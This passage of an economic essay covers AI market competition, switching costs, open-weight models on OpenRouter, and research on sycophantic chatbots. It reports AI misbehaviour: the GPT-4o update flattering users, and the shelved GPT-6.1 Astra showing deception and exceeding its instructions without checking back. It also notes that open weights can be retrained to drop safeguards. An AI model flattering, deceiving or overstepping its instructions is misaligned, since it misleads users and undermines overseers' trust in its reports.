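OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the agreement has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also keeps control of its safeguards and runs the models only in the cloud. The wording on weapons is narrower than the summary suggests, because it stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. It also said the government should not label Anthropic a risk.

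The timing makes it hard to credit the dispute with most of Anthropic's growth.

| Month in 2026 | Change in Anthropic's share, in points | Change in OpenAI's share, in points | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +2.8 | −0.9 | Hegseth orders the new contract terms |
| February | +4.9 | −1.5 | Anthropic refuses on the 26th, OpenAI agrees on the 27th |
| March | +6.2 | +0.8 | Anthropic receives the formal letter on the 4th |
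| April | +3.8 | −2.9 | – |

OpenAI signed its agreement one day before the end of February, so the backlash can have had little effect on that month's figures. By then Anthropic had made about three-fifths of its gain between April 2025 and April 2026. Claude was also becoming better known among consumers. 9to5Mac reports that its app first entered the American App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. It reached first place on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026).

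March was Anthropic's best month, and publicity from the dispute may well have helped. The dispute added about 1.3 points if Anthropic would otherwise have repeated its February gain, or about 3.4 if it would have fallen back to January's pace. Either figure is small compared with a rise of more than 26 points in a year. OpenAI's share also rose in March, so there is no sign that firms left it in protest that month. Its share fell in April, perhaps because some firms had waited for their subscriptions to run out, but Anthropic's competing products also improved around that time, and the figures can't separate these causes.

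The dispute also worried some of Anthropic's business customers. The company's lawyer told a judge in March that more than 100 had contacted it with doubts about continuing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the finance chief's estimate that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to stress the damage because it was asking the court for urgent help. Days earlier, Amodei had reassured customers that the label would not affect the vast majority of them.

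Courts have since disagreed about the department's two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The safety restrictions thus put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage, because they made Claude unacceptable to a very large buyer. Unlike an ordinary dissatisfied customer, that buyer could also make other firms nervous about using Claude.

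### Did firms pay more for the same performance?

Kharazian argued in March that performance couldn't fully explain Anthropic's growth. Its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex were roughly comparable, and Codex was cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic had to limit customers' usage because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", and mentioned a pop star and a senator who had started using it.

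This is weak evidence that firms were paying for a brand. Ramp measures spending, and it was Kharazian who judged that the two products performed alike. Tools with similar benchmark scores can still perform differently on a particular firm's code, and engineers who use both every day might notice. Most of Anthropic's new customers in January had also kept OpenAI, so they had not chosen the more expensive product over the cheaper one. They may have used each for the work it did best.

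Whether Claude costs more also depends on when and how one measures. In late September firms on Ramp paid an average of $0.73 per million tokens for Anthropic's models and $0.80 for OpenAI's. Four weeks later the averages were $0.61 and $0.46. These averages depend partly on which models the firms chose, so they don't compare the prices of equivalent models. Another index, cited by 许, put Anthropic's price at $0.83 and OpenAI's at $0.45 in the autumn.

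There was a limit to what firms would pay for a better model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* looked at Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Kharazian considered the best on the market when it came out. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic, while Sol accounted for 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Another obstacle was that Anthropic told users it would keep their data for 30 days. But some firms have since made cheaper models the company-wide default, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and open-weight models are adding to the pressure on prices.

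There may be a premium for Claude, but it seems modest, and nobody has shown how much of it comes from brand. The economist Kharazian has also moved away from the idea that customers are especially loyal, warning by May that outages and usage limits had made Claude worse and that the cost of moving to Codex was "minimal".

### Could lock-in come from software above the model?

Switching costs are low today but may rise later. Narayanan and Kapur agree in *Up the Stack* that firms can change models easily. Several companies make models of similar quality, public benchmarks let buyers compare them, and routing software can send the same request to any of them. Competition in such a market should eventually push prices down to the cost of producing a token.

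That would leave AI companies unable to recover their investment. Narayanan and Kapur start from an estimate that the industry will spend $4 to 8 trillion on infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a 5% profit margin, companies would need revenue of $16 to 32 trillion a year to earn that back over five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to profit from products built on the models, where the companies can make it harder for customers to leave.

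A firm that uses an AI model to summarise customers' emails, sending each one with a short instruction, can change suppliers in an afternoon. Switching would be harder if the firm used an AI agent to handle complaints from start to finish. Over two years, the agent could build up a record of past cases and of which manager must approve a large refund, and get access to the firm's accounts. Staff could forget how they used to do the job. A rival's model might be just as capable, but the firm would have to rebuild everything around it. Narayanan and Kapur think that an agent working with every team in a company could become a "digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They see an early version in Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

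Contracts can have a similar effect. AI companies already offer deals that commit a customer to several years or a minimum amount of spending. Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that firms already buy, which makes the AI look free.

Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge several obstacles to this strategy. Most of a firm's important data sits in software from established companies such as Salesforce and SAP, so an AI developer may never control it. Open standards could let firms connect a new agent to the same data and tools. Experienced buyers will ask for a way out before signing, and competition regulators can easily inspect contracts. Attempts to create network effects have also done badly so far. OpenAI's shop for customised versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and few firms would stay with Claude for its plug-ins. Narayanan and Kapur still want governments to set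 rules now on moving data between suppliers, because such rules are harder to introduce once customers are locked in.

### Signs of lock-in so far

There is little evidence yet that firms have become dependent on one supplier. Ramp found that the 1% of firms that spend most on AI per employee typically use several suppliers. These firms have gone furthest in building AI into their work, so if deep use produced lock-in to one company, it should have appeared among them first. Lock-in is still possible, however, because each task might depend on a particular supplier.

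Autonomous agents also seem to be less common than their makers suggest. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) examined when firms use AI. Software that worked around the clock would do a seventh of its work, or about 14%, on Sundays, but Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. That is a reasonable reading, but an agent that handles invoices or complaints as they come in would also be busiest on weekdays, and a firm could still depend on it heavily.

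The kind of use that Narayanan and Kapur worry about is growing. Between June and October 2026, customer service and support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian thinks much of this spending may be for chatbots that answer customers, which are more closely tied to a firm's records and procedures than a programmer's assistant is.

Firms may become locked in to the makers of AI products rather than the developers of the underlying models. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reports that the largest AI contracts on Ramp are often for customer-service agents and other specialised products that don't depend on a particular model company. The makers of these products can switch models. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but has now built a new one on Kimi K3, an open-weight model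 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The same article describes another company that is moving document review from Claude to its own model.

The developer of a new and safer model would find it much easier to enter a market where law firms buy their software from a company like Harvey. The developer would have to convince Harvey, and Harvey's customers would then get the new model without changing how they work. If Anthropic or OpenAI supplied the software directly, the developer would have to persuade each law firm to give up a system that already held information about its cases.

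## Open-weight models on a marketplace with easy switching

A company like Harvey can change models more easily if it doesn't need a separate contract and separate software for each developer. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, gives programmers access to hundreds of AI models through one account. To switch models, a programmer mostly just changes the model's name in the code. If customers stay with the leading AI companies because of switching costs, those companies should find it harder to keep customers on OpenRouter than elsewhere.

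### How OpenRouter works

Some of the models are closed, and only the developer and its partners can run them. The others are open-weight, so any company with suitable chips can host them and sell access. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 20 companies hosted some of these models, and that the competition pushed prices down. OpenRouter can send each request to the cheapest or fastest host, or to a different model if the first is unavailable. It charges a 5.5% fee when users buy credit. Each model's page shows its price, speed and usage.

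Switching still takes some work, because instructions written for one model may work less well with another, and a careful programmer will test the new model before relying on it. But OpenRouter removes most of the other obstacles.

OpenRouter's users are not typical. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app and firms that buy directly from a developer. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, points out that programming tools and apps for chatting with invented characters account for an unusually large part of its traffic. People who choose a marketplace probably also care more than most about price and the freedom to switch. OpenRouter is therefore a good place to see how customers behave when switching is easy, but a poor guide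 to market shares elsewhere.

### New models spread within weeks

Fradkin tracked daily use of AI models around three releases in early 2025. Each time, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook several similar models without any visible fall in their use, so it may have attracted new work. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, but its first version was free.

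These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and OpenRouter's daily volume grew about fivefold during the three months, so a rival could have lost customers to the new model while gaining others.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. But an app's total combines the choices of many people, so it doesn't show that any one person uses several models. Demirer and colleagues, who also had data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service, found that more than half of these firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the rest still gave over 90% of their work to one model, which looks more like experimenting than relying on several.

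The most-used model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten leading models in December 2025 had held just 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. In Arthur's model, by contrast, each sale makes the leader harder to displace.

Some customers do stay with a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens without seeing the text itself. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started later were much less likely to stay.

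Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the first model to make a task possible keeps the customers who needed it, because they build their software around it. That is plausible, but the early users may have been keener, and the later ones had newer models to try. Even in the loyal groups, about 60% of users were no longer using the model in the fifth month. Some had probably moved to a newer model from the same company, as Claude's users did in February.

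### Does price matter to buyers?

Aubakirova and colleagues also compared price and use across models. A model that was 10% cheaper than another was used only about 0.5 to 0.7% more, which they took as a sign that demand responds little to price.

The line doesn't show that, because better models tend to cost more. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per million tokens, a weak one costs $1, and customers buy the same amount of each. A line through these two points is flat. Yet if the strong model's price fell to $5, its sales might double, because customers would get the same quality for half the money. In a comparison between models, higher quality can offset the effect of a higher price on sales.

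It is better to compare prices for the same model. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day differences in what hosts charged for the same model, and estimated that a host that cut its price by 10% sold slightly over 10% more. Buyers clearly respond to price when quality is equal, but some of the extra sales came from other hosts of the same model, so total demand for the model responds less.

They seem much less willing to move between open and closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, covers the six months to February 2026. Developers hardly ever changed a model's listed price, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by company and tier. When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product of the same kind (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product of the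 other kind rose by less than 0.1%.

The estimate of how much a product's sales respond to its own price is less reliable. Assuming a smaller total market raises the estimated change in sales from about 8% to 11% for a 10% price change. Lisk also tested only one way of dividing the market. Open models are mostly cheap and closed ones mostly expensive, so the real division may be between customers who want a cheap model and those who want the best one.

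### The fall in closed models' share

Open models overtook closed ones soon after Lisk's data end. The later figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) and from Tunguz (2026), an investor and blogger.

| Period | Models counted | Share of OpenRouter's tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | All closed models | About 80% | Nagle and Yue |
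| Late 2025 | All closed models | About two-thirds | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| August 2025–February 2026 | Closed models among the most used | 75% | Lisk |
| Mid-2026 | All closed models | 30.9% | Tunguz |
| January 2025 | Closed models from four US companies | 64% | Taboga |
| January 2026 | Closed models from four US companies | 62% | Taboga |
| July 2026 | Closed models from four US companies | 23% | Taboga |

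Closed models' share fell from 80% to 31% if the later figure is Tunguz's, which leaves out tokens from models not identified as open or closed. That figure is a better match for the 80% than the 23% figure, which covers only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The share of those four American companies fell from 62% to 23% within six months, a proportionally similar drop.

Weekly use of these companies' closed models rose from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens between January and July 2026, while use of all other models rose from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. Open models therefore gained mainly by taking most of the new work. Some customers did switch, though. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

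Token counts also exaggerate the change, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, produced about 130 million tokens in a standard set of tests, while the typical model produced 63 million. A customer who switches to a wordier model raises that model's share of tokens without getting more work done.

Closed models also bring in more money per token. They earned over 95% of the revenue when they had 80% of the tokens. If they still cost six times as much, a 31% share of tokens would give them this share of revenue:

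6 × 0.309 / (6 × 0.309 + 0.691) = 0.73, or 73%.

### Why did buyers pay six times as much?

The sixfold difference comes from Nagle and Yue, who compared the average prices customers paid for closed and open models in 2025. At release, new open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance on benchmarks, and they caught up within three to six months. Demirer and colleagues found an even bigger price difference, with open models about 90% cheaper than closed models with equal benchmark scores.

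Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had chosen a closed model when a cheaper open one had better scores. If all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Nagle and Yue estimated the saving across the whole market at $24.8 billion for 2025. That is a bold extrapolation from less than 1% of the market, and it gives no value to any advantage that benchmarks miss. They list possible reasons for the customers' choices but could not separate the effects of each.

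The work of connecting to a new supplier can't be the main reason customers stayed, because OpenRouter had already removed most of it. Customers still have to test a new model, which may take a lot of work for a company whose product depends on the answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied another service that offers open-weight models from many hosts, and found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. This is consistent with a reluctance to repeat the tests, though figures from a single period can't show why people stayed.

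A small difference in quality can also justify a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model costs 6 cents per attempt and completes 90 out of 100 tasks, while an open one costs 1 cent per attempt and completes 81. If an employee has to fix each failure at a cost of $1, a hundred tasks cost $16 with the closed model ($6 for the model and $10 for repairs) and $20 with the open one ($1 and $19). The open model is cheaper overall only if fixing a failure costs less than about 56 cents.

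The way people used the models fits this explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's use, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Mistakes matter more in programs, where they can take hours to find, than in stories, where they are usually harmless. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that closed models have won the most valuable office work through agents. But Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for such a small improvement, which is probably right for simple tasks.

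Trust matters more to some buyers than to others. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold liable, and downloaded weights don't come with one. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Australia has banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems. An American company can host a Chinese model and keep customers' data out of China, but that doesn't fix any faults in the model itself. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models rose from about 1% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, so distrust did not stop customers there from using them. Distrust probably explains more of the price gap among the large institutions that buy elsewhere.

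Customers may also not have noticed that open models had improved, much as many Google users misjudged Bing. OpenRouter's customers pay for every token and can see all the prices, so they are probably more attentive than people using a free search engine. Nobody has tested this by paying programmers to try another model for two weeks.

Quality on difficult work seems the best explanation of the four, because it accounts for both the pattern across tasks and the timing of the change. Open models gained most in the first half of 2026, and by July Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model performance. But gradual learning by customers would produce a similar pattern. The best open models are also no longer so cheap. Running the index's tests cost only 29% less on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kimi K3 gives long answers. Kimi K3 also worked at half the speed.

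### Do training costs make AI a natural monopoly?

Easy switching helps customers only if they have several suppliers to choose from. AI might become a natural monopoly, which is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. This could happen because a developer has to pay for training before it earns anything, while each answer afterwards costs little.

Korinek and Vipra argue that this pressure is growing. Spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled each year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The market is also growing, and they leave open whether it or the spending will grow faster.

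Suppose customers pay AI companies a total of $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company must spend $5 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most eight such companies. If training costs triple each year while the $40 billion surplus doubles, the limit falls to five companies in the first year, three in the second and two in the third. If both triple each year, the limit stays at eight.

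Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a company doesn't have to train the best model to compete. They cite an estimate that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a better model the following year, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib also think training costs are modest compared with sales. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in sales OpenAI expected in 2025.

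Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the best models from those a few months behind. Korinek and Vipra worry about rising costs, which apply to the best models, while Goldstein and Salib describe falling costs, which apply to the followers. A few companies could therefore dominate the frontier while dozens compete just behind it. OpenRouter looks much like this. The number of developers on it almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85. Most of the newcomers released open models, and the number of closed developers hardly changed.

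Following the leaders may not stay cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. The accusation is disputed. If such copying is important to followers, the leaders could raise followers' costs by preventing it. Followers also need enough chips to serve their customers. Taboga notes that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3.

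Korinek and Vipra's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a company with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, so its lead could grow from months to years. Interconnects considers this danger overblown. The open models' gains in 2026 are evidence that the gap hasn't been widening so far, but it could still widen later.

### Safety when anyone can change the weights

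Fast turnover helps a safer model that arrives late. On OpenRouter, it could win customers within weeks, without having to overcome years of accumulated users. But a rival could displace it just as quickly, and that rival might come from a less careful company. A safe leading model would therefore give only brief protection unless its likely replacements were safe too.

Competition between hosts also makes it expensive to add safeguards. If a host adds safety checks to an open-weight model and charges 5% more to pay for them, Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies the host will lose slightly over 5% of its sales. This assumes customers don't value the checks, which is likely when the checks mainly protect other people.

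The developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies, and anyone with the skill and computing power can train a copy to ignore its original limits. Customers on OpenRouter already use modified versions of open models, though most people who modify a model are adapting it to a particular job.

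Even an unmodified model can behave differently from one host to another. Li and colleagues point out that hosts add different safety filters and may compress the weights in different ways to save memory, so a safety test on one host's version may not apply to another's. Li and colleagues measured speed, price and reliability, not safety, so the size of the difference in safety between hosts is unknown.

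Open weights also let a small developer offer a safer design without paying to train a model from scratch. It could start from a popular open model, improve the safeguards and sell the result through the same marketplace. Like Rust, the new version could use much of what people had already built for the old one. Someone could also remove the safeguards, and no company could then recall the altered copies.

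## GPT-4o and users' preference for a flattering model

When customers can switch as easily as they can on OpenRouter, the models they like best should win. Easy switching helps a safer design only if people like it at least as much as its rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

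Researchers call this fault sycophancy: agreeing with, praising or reassuring users more than they deserve. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled anger, urged people to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw a risk that the model would harm users' mental health and that they would rely on it too much.

### How the update got through

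After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for things like accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

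Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and users' liking for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give its real weights. They illustrate how a modest change in training can reverse which answer a model learns to give.

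OpenAI's standard tests of the new version mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI favoured the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

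The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and its own monitoring had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

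Users' ratings helped produce the flattery and get it released, but their complaints helped end it. One likely reason for the difference is that a thumbs-up records how a single answer feels, whereas people may need to see many answers to notice that the model praises everything.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight months later, a campaign called Keep4o was still asking for it back, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

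On 7 October one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, without the training data or methods, so that OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. Once the weights were public, however, OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model from everyone, as it did with the April update in about a day. Developers can still pay to use GPT-4o in their own software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this will end in January 2027.

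The campaign was not clearly a demand for flattery, because the version people wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn earlier. The campaigner behind the October proposal praised GPT-4o for following jokes and tone of voice in a live video conversation, which is a real ability. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that people also protested in November 2026 when OpenAI set a retirement date for that model, complaining that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. Some of the attachment may be to a familiar product. The protests show that some users feel strongly, but they don't show how many do. Experiments are a better test of whether people prefer flattery itself.

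### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes a similar question from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

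The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and another to treat them as unreasonable, and they randomly assigned each person to one of them. The table compares people who got the approving AI with those who got the disapproving one.

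| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or from an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

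Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Despite these effects, people preferred the approving AI. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again (13% more likely in the live conversations). Cheng and colleagues concluded that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery and that market forces alone are unlikely to do so.

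However, the experiments had no neutral AI. They compared the flattering model with one that treated the user's behaviour as unacceptable, which few people enjoy. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise could also come from disapproval making people more willing, rather than flattery making them less willing. Each person used only one kind of AI, so nobody chose between them.

### Does the preference survive a fairer comparison?

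In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which AI they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one, well above the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

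The preference also lasted beyond first use. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a flattering AI felt increasingly understood by it and found it more helpful than users of a neutral AI found theirs. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

The evidence of harm was weaker when the comparison was with a neutral AI. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that the disapproving AI may account for part of them.

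Other researchers have found that people dislike flattery once it becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels, from critical to gushing, and had about 1,000 people rate them. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became heavy. Participants may have been unusually alert to flattery because the questionnaire also asked whether the AI was siding with them just to please them. Even so, participants rated gushing replies to personal relationship problems as warmer than merely sycophantic ones.

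*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) describes an experiment with 224 people that separated praise from agreement. People trusted an AI less when it complimented them and changed its position to match theirs, but more when it changed its position and kept a neutral tone. This is worrying because the neutral AI abandoned its view just as readily, but in a way that was harder to notice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one OpenAI model by changing its instructions, then tested how often each gave correct answers while a simulated user argued for a wrong one. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed politics with one of the versions or got its advice on writing emails. Participants found the accuracy-first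 version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

But the two flattering versions did no better than the ordinary model on any of these ratings. So a developer has little to gain from adding flattery to a typical model, though it may lose some approval by removing existing flattery. That loss is a drawback of making the model safer, even though the final emails were about equally good across versions. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage from extra flattery.

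### Why users don't correct the fault

Customers can reward or punish only what they notice. Someone who asks an AI for advice can tell at once whether the answer is pleasant, but may never learn that a more critical answer would have saved a friendship. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues report that people called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

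People do rely less on a model when they can check its errors. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose model endorsed false statements to please them relied on it in only 58% of cases and trusted it less by the end. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that some users also test for flattery by comparing several assistants or checking one for consistency. But this takes effort, and some people in distress or isolation sought out the reassurance.

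Warning people about flattery helps only a little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them slightly less willing to use the AI again. About 56 of every 100 people who had not seen it would be more willing than the average person who had. But the warning did not measurably change how right people thought they were or whether they wanted to make amends. So a label could shift a little demand towards a more honest assistant without protecting people who keep using the flattering one.

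Rare dangers are even harder for customers to punish. Suppose a new version gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests it in 20,000 conversations. The test has only an 18% chance of including even one such case, though it would easily detect a rise in approval from 50% to 52%. Yet if 500 million people each have one conversation a week after the release, about 5,000 of them will get the harmful advice every week. Some may even press thumbs-up because the advice was what they wanted to hear.

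Selection by customers generally has this problem, because most buyers of an AI model will never experience a catastrophic failure before choosing it and can't see when a model avoids one. A fault that pleases many people a little can therefore influence customers' choices more than a danger that hurts a few people badly. To protect people, someone such as the developer or a regulator has to look for the danger deliberately.

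### The model that OpenAI did not release

After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over faults in a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on such grounds. The model was due in October, and OpenAI had described it as the most advanced model in areas including software engineering and science. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back.

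This is the clearest evidence here that competition doesn't always push developers towards less safe models. OpenAI gave up a stronger product while in a close contest with Anthropic and Google, before any customer could complain.

Commercial interest may have pointed the same way, though. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the model's main improvement was in working without human help. A business that gives such a model access to its accounts will care a great deal if the model exceeds its instructions or lies about what it did. Customers eventually notice these faults, unlike slightly too much agreement, so a developer that wants to keep its customers has a commercial reason to fix them.

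OpenAI also gave up fairly little by delaying. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, so it still had new products to sell. By late November it was introducing GPT-6.2. A company that had fallen behind, or had only one model ready, would have given up much more by waiting. The decision therefore shows that a leading developer will sometimes put safety ahead of an early release, but not how much it would give up to do so.

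### Do customers pay for safety?

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own study liked the most accurate version least. Both findings can be true, because people may sincerely value honesty and still fail to recognise it, or find it unpleasant when it is directed at them.

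These experiments measured ratings, stated intentions and choices between free conversations. Participants weren't asked to spend their own money, so the results don't show how much extra anyone would pay for a safer model. The customers who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's military agreement did act on their principles, but they were objecting to the company's conduct rather than its model's behavior.

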